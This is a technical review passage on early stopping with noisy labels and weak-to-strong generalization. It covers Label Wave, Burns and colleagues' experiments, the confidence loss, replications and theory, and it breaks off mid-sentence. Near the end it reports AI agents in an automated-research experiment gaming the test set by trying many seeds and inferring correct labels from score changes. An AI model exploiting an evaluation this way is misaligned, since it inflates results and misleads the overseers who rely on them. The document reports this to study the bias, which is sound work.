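Pan and colleagues prove this for cases where the true error rates add to less than one for every response. A systematic error can break that condition. If raters always mark a certain kind of good response as bad, $\mu$ is 1 for those responses and no reweighting can recover the right rating. The corrected loss also doesn't replace a stopping rule, because a large network can still memorise individual ratings.

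### Label Wave: stopping without validation labels

A developer with no correct labels to spare can look for signs of memorisation in the training set itself. Yuan, Feng and Liu (2025), in *Early Stopping Against Label Noise Without Validation Data*, count how many training examples get a different prediction from one epoch to the next. If $\hat{y}_i^{\,t}$ is the model's prediction for example $i$ after epoch $t$, the count is

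$$PC_t = \sum_i \mathbb{1}\left[\hat{y}_i^{\,t} \neq \hat{y}_i^{\,t-1}\right],$$

where the bracket contributes 1 if the prediction changed and 0 if it did not. The given labels do not appear in the formula. The method, Label Wave, works as follows.

1. Train for one epoch and record the prediction for every training example.
2. Count the predictions that differ from those of the previous epoch.
3. Average the count over the last few epochs to smooth out chance variation.
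4. Apply the usual patience rule to this average, treating each new low as an improvement.

Suppose the smoothed counts are 9,000, 5,000, 3,500, 4,100, 4,600, 4,300 and 2,000. With a patience of two, training stops after the fifth epoch and the method returns the third checkpoint. Training for seven epochs would have reached the lower count of 2,000, but by then the model may have settled on the wrong labels it has memorised. The method should therefore return the checkpoint at the first clear minimum, and too much patience could make it return a later one.

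The count falls at first because the model's predictions settle as it learns patterns that many examples share. When it starts to fit wrong labels, this also disturbs its predictions for correctly labelled examples. In an experiment on CIFAR-10 with 40% uniform noise, Yuan and colleagues found that after the lowest test error, more than half of the correctly labelled training images no longer received consistent predictions over eight epochs. The count rose with the test error, then fell again later as the network memorised each label.

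Label Wave was tested on seven image datasets and one set of news articles, with several network designs, optimisers and kinds of noise. The accuracy of the checkpoint it chose was usually less than one percentage point below the best in the run. With 40% uniform noise on CIFAR-10, the gap was about half a point. It was 0.9 points with 40% input-dependent noise and 0.25 points with real annotators' errors at a similar rate. In two settings, the reported accuracy of the chosen checkpoint is higher than the reported maximum, which is impossible within a single run, so the smallest gaps may not be exact.

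Label Wave also beat stopping on held-out noisy labels, mainly because it leaves more data for training. The table gives test accuracy in per cent with 40% uniform noise and ordinary cross-entropy loss.

| Stopping method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| 5% of the data held out | 80.3 | 49.7 |
| 10% held out | 79.9 | 48.4 |
| 20% held out | 78.9 | 46.0 |
| 30% held out | 77.4 | 43.7 |
| Label Wave, all data used for training | 81.6 | 51.0 |

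When the researchers trained on only 80% of CIFAR-10, Label Wave scored about 79.4%. So roughly 2.2 points of its 2.7-point lead over validation with 20% held out seem to come from the extra training data, and half a point from a better choice of checkpoint. A developer could recover some of those 2.2 points without Label Wave by using held-out data to find a good stopping epoch, then training a new model on all the data for that many epochs.

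Yuan and colleagues say that Label Wave does not apply when there are few or no wrong labels, or when strong regularisation prevents the unstable phase. The count may then never rise, but early stopping may not be needed in those cases.

A wrong rule that the model learns easily is more dangerous. The model could change its answer once on each headline that names an African country, then keep the new answer. The count of changed answers would keep falling even as clean accuracy fell, so the method would give no warning. The input-dependent errors in the image tests evidently did disturb the networks' predictions, but keyword errors might not.

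Fine-tuning a language model for three epochs gives Label Wave only two counts of changed predictions, so the developer would have to compare predictions every few hundred steps instead. Developers also often lower the learning rate towards the end of fine-tuning, which makes predictions more stable whether or not the model is memorising, whereas the standard setup in the image experiments kept the rate fixed. Label Wave came within about half a point of the best checkpoint in the only text experiment, but that experiment used a small three-layer network on pretrained word vectors, so the method's value for pretrained language models is still unknown.

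## Overfitting to a weak supervisor: what the experiments show

In weak-to-strong training, a weaker model (the supervisor) labels the whole training set, and a stronger model (the student) learns from those weak labels. Any weak labels held back for validation contain the same kinds of mistake as the training labels, so a stopping rule based on them can favor checkpoints where the student copies the supervisor's mistakes.

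Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI introduced this setup in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023) as a stand-in for a future problem in which people must supervise models more capable than themselves. They had correct labels for every task but did not train the student on them, so they could measure how much worse it performed because of the weak labels. Their procedure has four steps.

1. Split the dataset in half and fine-tune a small pretrained model on the first half, with correct labels. This is the supervisor.
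2. Use the supervisor to label the second half. On the language tasks, each label is a probability, such as a 70% chance that the answer is yes.
3. Fine-tune a larger pretrained model on those weak labels. This is the student.
4. Fine-tune another copy of the larger model on correct labels. Its score is called the ceiling.

The main measure of success is the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{student} - \text{supervisor}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{supervisor}}.$$

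If the supervisor scores 70%, the student 81% and the ceiling model 90%, the PGR is 11/20, or 55%. A student that copied all its supervisor's answers would have a PGR of zero. The same gain in accuracy raises the PGR more when the gap between supervisor and ceiling is smaller. One point of accuracy adds 5 points of PGR if the gap is 20 points, and 20 if the gap is 5.

Burns and colleagues used pretrained models from the GPT-4 family, the largest of which took about ten million times as much computation to train as the smallest. They tested the models on 22 language tasks with yes-or-no answers, chess puzzles, and reward modelling, where the model predicts which of two chatbot responses a person preferred. The student beat its supervisor in nearly every case. On the language tasks, the largest students often had a PGR above 50%. On chess, the PGR ranged from about zero with the smallest supervisors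 to over 40% when the student and supervisor were closer in size. On reward modelling, it was usually only about 10%.

### Why agreement with the supervisor can mislead

When the supervisor also labels the validation set, noisy accuracy is simply the share of held-out examples on which the student agrees with the supervisor. For a task with two classes, let $a$ be the supervisor's accuracy. Let $p$ be how often the student agrees with the supervisor where the supervisor is right, and $q$ how often it agrees where the supervisor is wrong. Then

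$$\text{agreement} = ap + (1-a)q, \qquad \text{clean accuracy} = ap + (1-a)(1-q).$$

The second formula contains $1-q$ because, with only two classes, a student that disagrees with a wrong answer must be right. Here are two checkpoints of a hypothetical student whose supervisor is right 70% of the time.

| | Early checkpoint | Late checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement where the supervisor is right ($p$) | 90% | 95% |
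| Agreement where the supervisor is wrong ($q$) | 40% | 60% |
| Overall agreement | 75% | 84.5% |
| Clean accuracy | 81% | 78.5% |

Agreement with the weak labels rises by 9.5 points while clean accuracy falls by 2.5. With a ceiling of 90%, the performance gap recovered (PGR) drops from 55% to 42.5%. A stopping rule based on agreement with the weak labels would choose the late checkpoint.

This happens whenever $q$ rises and $p$ rises by less than $(1-a)/a$ times as much, because clean accuracy then falls. In the example, $p$ had to rise by at least 8.6 points to prevent this, but it rose by only 5. If the supervisor had been right 90% of the time, a rise of 2.2 points would have been enough. Validation on weak labels is therefore most dangerous when the supervisor is poor.

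Random errors don't cause this problem, because the student is right equally often whether the held-out label is right or wrong. Then $q = 1 - p$, so the two shares can't rise together. But a weak model's mistakes depend on the content of the examples, so a student can learn to predict them. *Accuracy Is Not Value* (2026) makes a similar point about choosing a supervisor, which is that we generally can't tell from the supervisors' own errors, or from their agreement on unlabelled examples, which errors a student will inherit.

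### How accuracy changed during training

Burns and colleagues measured students' accuracy against correct test labels throughout training. In reward modelling, accuracy typically rose until the end of training if the student was close in size to its weak supervisor. If the student was much larger, accuracy often rose at first but began to fall well before the end of the first epoch.

At this point the student had not yet seen any example twice. BERT needed several passes over the data to memorise many random wrong labels, so memorisation of particular examples is an unlikely cause here. More likely, the student learned general patterns in its supervisor's mistakes and repeated them on new examples. A one-epoch limit would not prevent this.

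To find out how much a perfect stopping rule could gain, Burns and colleagues picked the checkpoint with the best score on the correct test labels. They call this cheating, since the setup assumes that nobody has correct labels. Compared with the end of training, picking this checkpoint typically added about 5 points of PGR on reward modelling and about 15 on the language tasks. On the language tasks, it also added about 10 points compared with stopping on held-out weak labels.

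For the language tasks, these figures fit the identity for the gain from early stopping:

$$\text{gain} = \underbrace{15}_{\text{best} - \text{final}} - \underbrace{10}_{\text{selection loss}} = 5 \text{ points of PGR}.$$

Good earlier checkpoints existed, but choosing among them with weak validation labels captured only about a third of the available gain. With uniform noise on AG-News, noisy validation labels captured nearly all of it. These figures compare medians over many tasks and pairs of models, and individual runs may differ considerably.

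The perfect rule's advantage is also somewhat overstated, as Burns and colleagues note, because the best test score is partly luck. Suppose ten checkpoints are equally good, and chance moves each measured score independently with a standard deviation of half a point. The highest score will then be about 0.8 points too high on average. If the gap between supervisor and ceiling is ten points, luck alone adds nearly 8 points of PGR. The real bias is probably smaller, because neighbouring checkpoints answer the same test questions similarly. It matters more for the 5-point gain on reward modelling than for the 15-point gain on the language tasks. But luck cannot explain why accuracy fell steadily for large gaps and not for small ones.

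Even perfect stopping left reward modelling far below its ceiling. Burns and colleagues got a larger gain by fine-tuning the student to predict the text of the conversations and responses before training it on weak labels, without telling it which responses people preferred. This raised the PGR by about 10 to 20 points. Combined with perfect stopping, it brought the PGR to between 30% and 40%, so the gains from the two methods at least partly added together.

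### A loss that lets the student disagree

Since a developer without correct labels can't use the perfect rule, Burns and colleagues tried to stop the student from learning the mistakes in the first place. Their confidence loss mixes each weak label with the student's own current answer. Let $w$ be the supervisor's probability that the answer is yes, $s$ the student's probability, and $\hat{s}$ the student's answer rounded to 0 or 1. The student trains with cross-entropy towards the target

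$$(1-\alpha)\,w + \alpha\,\hat{s}.$$

The weight $\alpha$ starts at zero and rises over the first fifth of training to 0.75 for the largest students and 0.5 for the others. The cut-off for rounding varies so that half of each batch counts as yes, which suits tasks where the two answers are equally common.

Suppose the supervisor gives a question a 30% chance of yes, and the student gives it 80%. At the start of training, the target is 0.3, which pulls the student strongly towards no. With $\alpha = 0.75$, the target is $0.25 \times 0.3 + 0.75 \times 1 = 0.825$, so the pull towards no disappears and the student keeps its answer. This stops the student from copying a mistake if yes is correct, but lets it keep its own mistake if no is correct. The method depends on the student being right more often than its supervisor when they disagree, just as early-learning regularisation depends on good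 early predictions.

For the smallest supervisor and the largest student, the confidence loss raised the median PGR on the language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%. With smaller students, it did slightly worse than ordinary training. It also reduced the benefit of a better stopping rule. When the gap in size was large, using correct labels instead of weak ones to choose the checkpoint added about 15 points of PGR after ordinary training, but only about 5 after training with the confidence loss. Because the confidence loss discourages copying, this reduction of about two-thirds is good evidence that copied mistakes caused much of the PGR lost by choosing checkpoints with weak labels.

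Burns and colleagues also tried more familiar remedies, including stronger weight decay, dropout, LoRA with various ranks and a loss designed for noisy labels, and saw no significant improvement. They did not tune these methods fully. Still, the LoRA result fits Kim and colleagues' finding that most of LoRA's advantage disappears when label errors depend on the input.

Keeping only the labels the supervisor was most confident in also had limited value. It helped when about 60% of the weak labels were right, but not when 70% to 80% were.

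### Copied mistakes and shared mistakes

Burns and colleagues found that, on test examples the supervisor got wrong, larger students agreed with it less often than smaller ones did. If overfitting to the supervisor depended only on capacity, larger students should have copied more of its mistakes. Burns and colleagues suggest that the errors of smaller pretrained models may be hard for larger ones to fit, at least with the limited data used in fine-tuning.

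The paper is inconsistent about whether early stopping contributed to this result. Its discussion of agreement describes the students as trained without early stopping, but its appendix describes stopping on held-out weak labels in the weak-to-strong experiments on language tasks. The same trend in overall agreement appeared on chess and reward modelling, where the appendix confirms that early stopping was not used, so stopping is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

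Students still repeated many mistakes. With ordinary training, their agreement with the supervisor was often higher than the supervisor's own accuracy. By the formula for agreement, this means

$$(1-a)q > a(1-p),$$

so the student repeated the supervisor's wrong answers more often than it rejected its right ones. With the confidence loss, agreement in a few settings fell below the student's own accuracy. That can happen only when $q$ is less than one half, which means that the student rejected most of its supervisor's mistakes.

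But a student can make the same mistakes as its supervisor without having learned them from the weak labels. Some questions are hard for both models, and two models trained on similar text may share misconceptions. Suppose a supervisor is wrong on 30% of examples, and the student gives the same wrong answer on half of them. These shared mistakes make up 15% of all examples. If the student would have got two-thirds of them wrong even when trained on correct labels, only 5 percentage points of its error are due to the weak labels. A student about as large as its supervisor would share most of the supervisor's mistakes even if both had trained on correct labels.

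This objection weakens the evidence on both sides. High agreement doesn't prove that a student has overfitted to its supervisor, and falling agreement doesn't prove that larger students resist overfitting, since they may just be able to answer more of the questions. Separating the two explanations would require measuring $q$ for the ceiling model and subtracting it from the student's, but Burns and colleagues' agreement results do not include the ceiling model.

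The accuracy curves are better evidence of overfitting. If a student answers a question correctly at one checkpoint and wrongly at a later one, it was evidently able to answer that question. When average test accuracy falls during training on weak labels, question difficulty can't explain the drop, because the questions are the same throughout.

Shared mistakes also limit how much any stopping rule can gain, because a mistake the student would have made anyway will probably appear in earlier checkpoints too. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) explains the student's improvement by the two models' complementary knowledge. A student that is right 60% of the time can learn from a supervisor that is right 70% of the time and end up at 75%, because each model correctly answers some questions that the other gets wrong. The study used 12 pairs of open models and 15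 language tasks to test whether the similarity of the two models' answers before training predicts how much the student improves. *Accuracy Is Not Value* cites the study as evidence that complementary knowledge matters in addition to the supervisor's accuracy. The most accurate available supervisor may therefore not be the best one for a given student.

### Mistakes that are easy or impossible to copy

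Burns and colleagues also built artificial supervisors to control how easy the mistakes were to copy. In one experiment, they trained linear classifiers on a language model's internal activations for science questions. Each supervisor could use only some of the features, while the student could use all of them and so could reproduce its supervisor exactly. The student was little more accurate than its supervisor, and it agreed with the supervisor much more often than the supervisor was right.

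They then replaced the supervisor's mistakes with random ones at the same rate, and the student was much more accurate than its labels. In a third version, they added random errors to the labels of a supervisor that used 300 features. The student averaged out the random errors but kept the systematic ones, so it ended up about as accurate as that supervisor had been before they added the errors.

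Another experiment fine-tuned whole models on several language tasks, again with the same error rate for each kind of mistake. How training progressed depended on which labels were wrong.

| Wrong labels | What the student learned |
|---|---|
| A weak model's own mistakes | Often the task at first, then the mistakes |
| The longest examples | The mistakes much sooner |
| Examples chosen at random | Often more of the task throughout training |

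When the wrong labels came from a weak model, there was often an early period in which a stopping rule could find a better checkpoint. When they depended on length, the student learned to reverse its answers on long examples almost at once, because length is such a simple feature. This left little time for a good checkpoint to appear. When the errors were random, there was little to gain from stopping early because the student often kept improving until the end of these short runs. Early stopping therefore seems to help most when the mistakes are learnable but harder to learn than the task itself.

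In the most extreme test, Burns and colleagues made copying trivial by adding to every prompt a sentence that gave the supervisor's answer as an opinion and asked what the model thought. The average PGR fell to 0.2% with ordinary training and 4.6% with the confidence loss, compared with about 20% and 80% on the original tasks. Results with the confidence loss varied widely, and it still helped on several tasks. When a student can copy its supervisor's answer from the prompt, training doesn't push it to use its own knowledge of the question. Early stopping can hardly help if the student learns to copy in the first few updates.

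Large language models learn from text written by people, so they may predict human judgements far more easily than the mistakes of a small model. Burns and colleagues warn that their results could be too optimistic for this reason. If human mistakes are easier to copy, the good early period of training, before the model overfits to those mistakes, might be shorter than in their experiments, or absent.

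### Replication with open models

EleutherAI repeated the experiments on language tasks with models that anyone can download. Llama 3 8B was the student and Qwen1.5 0.5B was the supervisor. The group trained the student with LoRA for up to three epochs and used held-out weak labels to decide when to stop. They used the area under the ROC curve instead of accuracy for both the stopping rule and the performance gap recovered (PGR).

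Four of the 25 datasets were so easy that every model scored almost perfectly. The student outperformed its supervisor on the other 21. Weak-to-strong training therefore works outside OpenAI's own models, even when weak labels are used to decide when to stop training.

EleutherAI's replication in open models did not compare the chosen checkpoints with the final ones or with those that correct labels would have selected, so it does not measure the selection loss. A positive PGR shows that the chosen checkpoint was better than the supervisor, but not that stopping improved it. If the supervisor scored 70% and the ceiling was 90%, a rule that chose a checkpoint scoring 78.5% over one scoring 81% would still produce a PGR of 42.5%.

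EleutherAI tested the confidence loss, which beat ordinary cross-entropy on 16 of the 21 datasets. But the differences were uneven, and neither of two statistical tests gave clear evidence of a typical benefit ($p = 0.135$ and $p = 0.079$). EleutherAI points out that this does not contradict Burns and colleagues, whose confidence loss had little effect when the supervisor and student differed in size by about this much.

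Other attempts to reduce overfitting also failed to help consistently. In one, the student relabelled its own training set, and a fresh copy trained on the new labels. If the first student is better than the supervisor, the second can copy its labels perfectly and still be better than the supervisor. Two rounds brought no consistent improvement. Discarding the 10% of examples on which a simple classifier disagreed most with the weak labels did worse than ordinary training. EleutherAI concludes that ordinary weak-to-strong training may already bring out nearly everything that the student knows about these tasks. If so, a better stopping rule would gain little here, but the replication would need scores for the other checkpoints to show whether this is true.

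### Filtering the weak labels instead of stopping

On harder tasks, better labels can help a great deal. In *How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?*, Shi, Cheng and colleagues (2025) used a two-stage method to train large models on smaller models' solutions to mathematics problems. The problems came from GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, and the harder MATH dataset. Llama 3 8B Instruct supervised Llama 3 70B, and DeepSeek 7B Chat supervised DeepSeek 67B.

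1. The supervisor answers each question ten times. Its confidence is the share of attempts that reach the most common answer.
2. The student trains only on questions where this confidence exceeds a threshold.
3. The trained student then answers the discarded questions several times, and the method again keeps only the confident answers.
4. A fresh copy of the original large model trains on both sets of answers together.

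The first two steps make up the first stage. The second stage is needed because filtering removes hard questions along with wrong answers. As the threshold rose, the average difficulty of the remaining questions fell from 3.48 to 2.66 on a five-level scale, and the share that were about counting and probability fell from 10.8% to 4.3%. Once the threshold passed a certain point, the student became less accurate even though its labels had become more accurate.

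The table gives accuracy in per cent. The figures for the supervisor and the ceiling follow from the reported accuracies and PGRs.

| Student and task | Supervisor | All weak labels | Stage 1 | Stage 2 | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, GSM8K | 74.8 | 75.2 | 80.3 | 81.5 | 80.4 |
| Llama 3, MATH | 23.8 | 27.2 | 34.4 | 35.2 | 33.2 |
| DeepSeek, GSM8K | 48.4 | 62.4 | 71.1 | 72.9 | 75.7 |
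| DeepSeek, MATH | 11.4 | 16.8 | 21.2 | 21.8 | 19.6 |

For Llama 3 on MATH, the paper reports 18.2% accuracy with all weak labels. If the reported PGR of 36% is correct, the other figures imply that this accuracy should be 27.2%.

Most of the improvement came from the first stage, and the second added between 0.6 and 1.8 points. The filter in the second stage was necessary. When Shi and colleagues added all the student's new answers for Llama 3 on GSM8K, accuracy stayed the same or fell by up to 1.2 points.

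In three of the four rows, the PGR is above 100%, with a maximum of 127%. A student can score above the ceiling because the ceiling is the score of another fine-tuned model. The step-by-step solutions that the smaller chat models wrote may have been better training material than the datasets' own solutions. Chance may also have played a part, since the MATH test had only 500 questions and a score of 35% therefore has a standard error of about two points. The result for each stage is also the best among several thresholds, which probably makes it slightly too high.

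Shi and colleagues describe the problem as overfitting to wrong labels, but they trained every student for two epochs and did not compare checkpoints. Removing wrong answers should help whether the student learns them late, learns them immediately, or only gets less useful training signal because of them. The experiment therefore shows that filtering can recover much of the gap on these tasks, but not that stopping earlier would have recovered any of it.

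### Evidence from newer models

More recent experiments have not filled this gap. *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) plots students' accuracy against the amount of pretraining they had, so its curves don't show when fine-tuning should stop. The study took 154 checkpoints from the pretraining of Pythia-6.9B and 317 from that of OLMo-7B, and fine-tuned each one on labels from a model with about a billion parameters. Students from early in pretraining did poorly. Later ones did better, until their accuracy levelled off and fluctuated. Every student trained on the weak labels for only one epoch, to reduce overfitting. This limit may not have been strict enough, because accuracy could fall within the first epoch in Burns and colleagues' reward-modelling runs.

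*From Linear to Nonlinear* (2025) tracks accuracy during weak-to-strong training on synthetic data. When data were abundant, the student's test accuracy came close to perfect and then fell as training continued. This matches the pattern for large gaps in reward modelling, but the student was a small network, not a language model.

*Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, describes an experiment at Anthropic in which nine AI agents based on Claude Opus 4.6 worked on the problem of training a strong model with a weak supervisor. The supervisor was Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat, the student was Qwen3-4B-Base, and the task was to predict which chatbot responses people prefer. Two of the researchers had spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached a PGR of 23% at best. The agents reached 97% within five days.

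This figure is biased in the same way as the result for the perfect stopping rule, and probably by more. The agents could submit predictions for scoring against correct test labels as often as they liked, so the test set became a validation set. Some agents tried many random seeds and kept the best. Others changed their answer to one question at a time and inferred the correct label from the change in score.

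The best method also worked on separate mathematics and coding datasets after the agents had tuned its settings, so selection does not explain all of the improvement. A different method, which had reached a PGR of 78%, gained only half a point when the researchers tried it with Claude Sonnet 4 and Anthropic's production training system, and a gain that small could be chance. Wen and colleagues report the PGR of finished models, not the accuracy of successive checkpoints, so their results do not show whether the students overfitted during training.

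A useful test on current models would record $p$ and $q$ separately at each checkpoint, which takes only a modest number of correct labels. If the supervisor is right on 70% of 500 correctly labelled examples, it is wrong on about 150. Each measured value of $q$ then has a standard error of about four points, so a rise from 40% to 60% would be easy to see. The accompanying fall in clean accuracy, from 81% to 78.5%, would be much less clear, because each of those scores has a standard error of nearly two points. A developer who watched only overall accuracy could miss the copying until accuracy had fallen further.

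## When theory says weak-to-strong training needs early stopping

Suppose a student can represent every answer its supervisor gives, sees unlimited weak labels and trains until its loss stops falling. Only a perfect copy of the supervisor reaches the lowest possible loss, so the student ends up with all of its supervisor's mistakes and a PGR of zero. If a student does better, something must have kept it from copying the supervisor perfectly. Training may have ended early, there may have been too few weak labels to show all of the supervisor's behaviour, or the student may have been unable to represent the mistakes. (A loss that rewards disagreement, such as the confidence loss, can also prevent a perfect copy.) Theorists have proved that each of these three can be enough, but only the first requires a stopping rule.

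### An example with two directions

Suppose a model's predictions have two components, and its error is the sum of the squared differences from the truth. The truth is $(1, 0)$ and the supervisor has learned $(0.9, 0.6)$. The supervisor is nearly right about the first component but has learned a false value of 0.6 for the second, so its error is $0.1^2 + 0.6^2 = 0.37$.

The student starts at $(0, 0)$ and trains on the supervisor's predictions. As in the linear model of the headlines, it learns each direction separately, at its own rate. If the rates are 1 and 0.1, then at time $t$ the student is at

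$$\left(0.9\,(1-e^{-t}),\; 0.6\,(1-e^{-0.1t})\right).$$

| Time | Student | Error against the truth | Error against the weak labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0, 0) | 1.00 | 1.17 |
| 1 | (0.57, 0.06) | 0.19 | 0.40 |
| 3 | (0.86, 0.16) | 0.045 | 0.20 |
| 10 | (0.90, 0.38) | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| 30 | (0.90, 0.57) | 0.34 | 0.001 |
| Limit | (0.90, 0.60) | 0.37 | 0 |

The best time to stop is about $t = 3$. By then the student has learned 95% of the supervisor's first component but only 26% of its mistake, and the student's error is about an eighth of the supervisor's. After that, the student mostly learns the rest of the mistake.

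Early stopping helps much less if the student learns both directions at rate 1. The student then moves in a straight line towards the supervisor and learns the mistake as fast as the truth. Its lowest error is 0.31, at about $t = 1.5$. Multiplying all the supervisor's predictions by 0.77 would give the same error without a student.

The last column of the table shows why validation on weak labels does not help here. The error against the weak labels falls until the end, so a patience rule would never stop the run. No other rule could find the right stopping time from the weak labels alone either. If the truth were $(0.9, 1.2)$ instead, the supervisor's error would be 0.36, almost the same as before, and the weak labels and the student's path would be exactly the same. But the second component would then be a real part of the truth that the supervisor had half learned, so the student would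 do best by training to the end. Stopping at $t = 3$ would leave it with an error of 1.09. To decide whether to stop early, the developer needs either some correct labels or a good reason to think that the truth lies in the directions the student learns fastest.

### Unlimited weak labels

Medvedev, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization Even in Random Feature Networks, Provably*, analysed a model in which early stopping is essential. The supervisor and student are both two-layer networks with a random first layer, and training adjusts only the second. The supervisor has few units, while the student has very many (infinitely many in the proofs). The supervisor has the lowest error its units allow, so its small size is the only source of its mistakes. The student starts from zero and trains on unlimited labels from the supervisor.

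After time $t$ the student's prediction is

$$f_t = \sum_k \left(1-e^{-\lambda_k t}\right) a_k\, e_k ,$$

where the $e_k$ are patterns over the inputs, $a_k$ is the amount of pattern $k$ in the supervisor's predictions and $\lambda_k$ is the rate at which the student learns it. The example above is this sum with two terms. As $t$ grows, every bracket approaches 1 and the student becomes the supervisor.

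Their main theorem assumes that the truth consists entirely of the $K$ patterns the student learns fastest. Choose a cut-off $S$ that is at least $K$, and let $\kappa$ be a share of the supervisor's squared error that is guaranteed to lie in patterns slower than the cut-off. If the truth has size 1 and training stops at time $T$, then

$$\text{student's error} \le \left(1-(1-\lambda_{S+1}^2T^2)\,\kappa\right)\times \text{supervisor's error} + \frac{e^{-\lambda_K T}}{2-e^{-\lambda_K T}} .$$

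The last term accounts for stopping before the student has learned the slowest true pattern, and it shrinks as $T$ grows. The other term grows with $T$ because the student starts to learn the mistakes. Both can be small at the same stopping time only if the student learns the slowest true pattern much faster than the mistakes. For example, suppose the supervisor's error is 0.10, $\kappa$ is 0.9 and the slowest true pattern has rate 1. If the mistakes have a rate of at most 0.01, the bound at the best stopping time is about 0.011. If their rate can be as high as 0.1, the bound is about 0.034.

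Medvedev and colleagues show that most of the supervisor's error lies in the slow patterns in two special cases. For one kind of linear network, the student's error is roughly the square of the supervisor's. For networks with ReLU activation, they prove that the student's error scales as the supervisor's error to the power of about 1.49, under a widely used assumption that the patterns behave like Gaussian variables. In simulations with supervisors of 16 to 256 units and a student of 16,384, the best student error was about $1.18\,L^{1.85}$, where $L$ is the supervisor's error. The gain disappeared when the student trained to convergence.

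They also prove that no stopping time can bring the student's error below $\tfrac34 L^2$, so a student cannot become nearly perfect by learning from a supervisor that is barely better than nothing. The limit applies to supervisors that could not improve by scaling all their predictions down. The supervisor at $(0.9, 0.6)$ could improve this way, which is why its student beat the limit of 0.10. Scaled down to $(0.69, 0.46)$, the supervisor has an error of 0.31, and the best stop gives its student an error of 0.13. Even a student that learned nothing in the second direction would have an error of 0.095, because the scaled-down supervisor understates the first.

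The limit also assumes that the student starts from zero. Medvedev and colleagues say it does not cover a student that starts with more knowledge of the task than its supervisor has, as a pretrained language model may. The theorem is therefore better evidence about how stopping works than about how much a fine-tuned language model could gain from it.

Oliveira and Paquette (2026), in *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory*, derived formulas for the student's error at every stopping time in the same kind of model. The error is the sum of a bias, which falls during training, and a variance, which rises. The bias is what the student would still get wrong on average over many possible supervisors, and the variance comes from chance features of the particular supervisor. At the end of training, the student's total error exactly equals the supervisor's.

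If the truth is a single pattern, they show that the student's error can fall to about the square of the supervisor's for ReLU networks too. The stopping time that achieves this is

$$T = \frac{\log m + \log(1/L)}{\lambda},$$

where $m$ is the number of units in the supervisor, $L$ is its error and $\lambda$ is the rate at which the student learns the true pattern. The developer knows $m$ but would need correct labels to measure $L$. A rough estimate is enough, however, because only the logarithm of $L$ matters. With 1,000 units, mistaking an error of 0.01 for 0.1 changes the stopping time by only a fifth.

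A wrong guess about $\lambda$ does far more damage. Patterns in this model have a degree, much as polynomials do, and with 100 input dimensions the student learns degree-two patterns roughly 100 times more slowly than degree-one patterns. Guessing the wrong degree would make the stopping time wrong by a similar factor. We can work out the rate for each degree from the unlabelled inputs, but not which degree the true pattern has.

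Real tasks probably mix simple and complex patterns, so there may be no good time to stop. Stopping once the student has learned the simple patterns leaves out the complex ones, but training long enough to learn those also makes the student copy the supervisor's equally complex mistakes. Oliveira and Paquette give examples in which, for this reason, the student's error cannot get as low as the square of the supervisor's. When the supervisor is too small to represent the truth at all, the student's error stays high no matter when training stops. Their theorems are about formulas that approximate the networks. They assume, with support from simulations, that the approximation is exact in the limit.

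### Too few weak labels to copy the supervisor

Real students have a limited number of weak labels, and a shortage can have the same effect as early stopping. *From Linear to Nonlinear* uses one model to study both plentiful and scarce weak labels. Each input contains two signals and some irrelevant noise. Each signal is either easy or hard. Hard signals can appear with either sign, so the linear supervisor cannot use them. The student is a two-layer network and can use both kinds.

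In the paper's simulation, 40% of inputs had only easy signals, 30% had only hard ones and 30% had one of each. The supervisor had to guess on the hard-only inputs, which limited it to about 85% accuracy, and it scored 85.1%. It was nearly always right on inputs with both kinds of signal because it could use the easy one. The student learned what the hard signals mean from these inputs.

The paper proves that, with abundant weak labels, there is a good time to stop, when the student predicts the true class of every training example, including those the supervisor labelled wrongly, and makes almost no mistakes on new inputs. The proof does not cover the later fall in accuracy, which ended at around the supervisor's level in the simulation with 20,000 weak labels. The paper suggests that the wrong labels come to dominate the updates once the student fits the correct ones confidently, as they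 do in Liu and colleagues' theorem on random errors.

With few weak labels, the student fits all of them, right and wrong, by memorising the noise in each input. If the amount of data is above a threshold, the student still makes almost no mistakes on new inputs, which researchers call benign overfitting. Below a similar threshold, the number of new inputs it gets wrong is at least 12% of the number of hard ones. In the simulation, training on 75 weak labels gave no gain over the supervisor, while training on 2,000 gave a clear gain without early stopping.

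The same rise and fall appeared with real images. The task was to classify pairs of handwritten digits as odd or even, with some digits dimmed to make them hard. Every student trained for 300 epochs.

| Weak labels | Supervisor's accuracy | Student's accuracy | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 86.1 | 84.6 | −1.4 |
| 1,000 | 85.9 | 88.3 | 2.4 |
| 1,500 | 86.4 | 88.5 | 2.0 |
| 2,000 | 86.7 | 87.4 | 0.8 |
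| 2,500 | 85.9 | 86.6 | 0.7 |

These are averages of only five runs, and the students' scores varied by one to four points between runs, so the decline after 1,000 labels may be partly chance.

The good stopping time in the abundant case depends on how strong and how common the easy signals are, which nobody knows for a real dataset. But a developer could look for it by tracking how often the student agrees with the weak labels on the training set. If the student disagrees with all the wrong labels and no others, this agreement rate equals the supervisor's accuracy. A developer who knew that the supervisor was right 85% of the time could therefore stop when agreement reached 85%. Prestopping uses a similar rule when there is no validation set. The developer could estimate the supervisor's accuracy with a standard error of 2.5 points by comparing its labels with about 200 correct ones.

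This would probably work less well with language models. In the theoretical model, the supervisor's answers on hard inputs depend largely on irrelevant noise, so its mistakes are close to random. If a supervisor's mistakes follow patterns, a student can reach 85% agreement with it while copying some of those mistakes and rejecting some right answers.

*Provable Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Benign Overfitting* (Wu and Sahai, 2025) proves a more extreme result without early stopping. The supervisor and student are linear classifiers with many more features than training examples, so many different weight vectors fit every label. Both models use the smallest of these vectors, which is the one gradient descent reaches when it starts from zero. The student could copy the supervisor exactly. Yet as the dataset grows, the supervisor's accuracy can approach 50%, no better than guessing, while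 the student's approaches 100%.

This works because the student's features emphasise the true direction more than the supervisor's do. The student fits the wrong labels by spreading small weights over a huge number of other features, and these have little effect on a new input. If $s$ is the strength of the true signal in the student's output and $c$ the strength of everything else, its accuracy is

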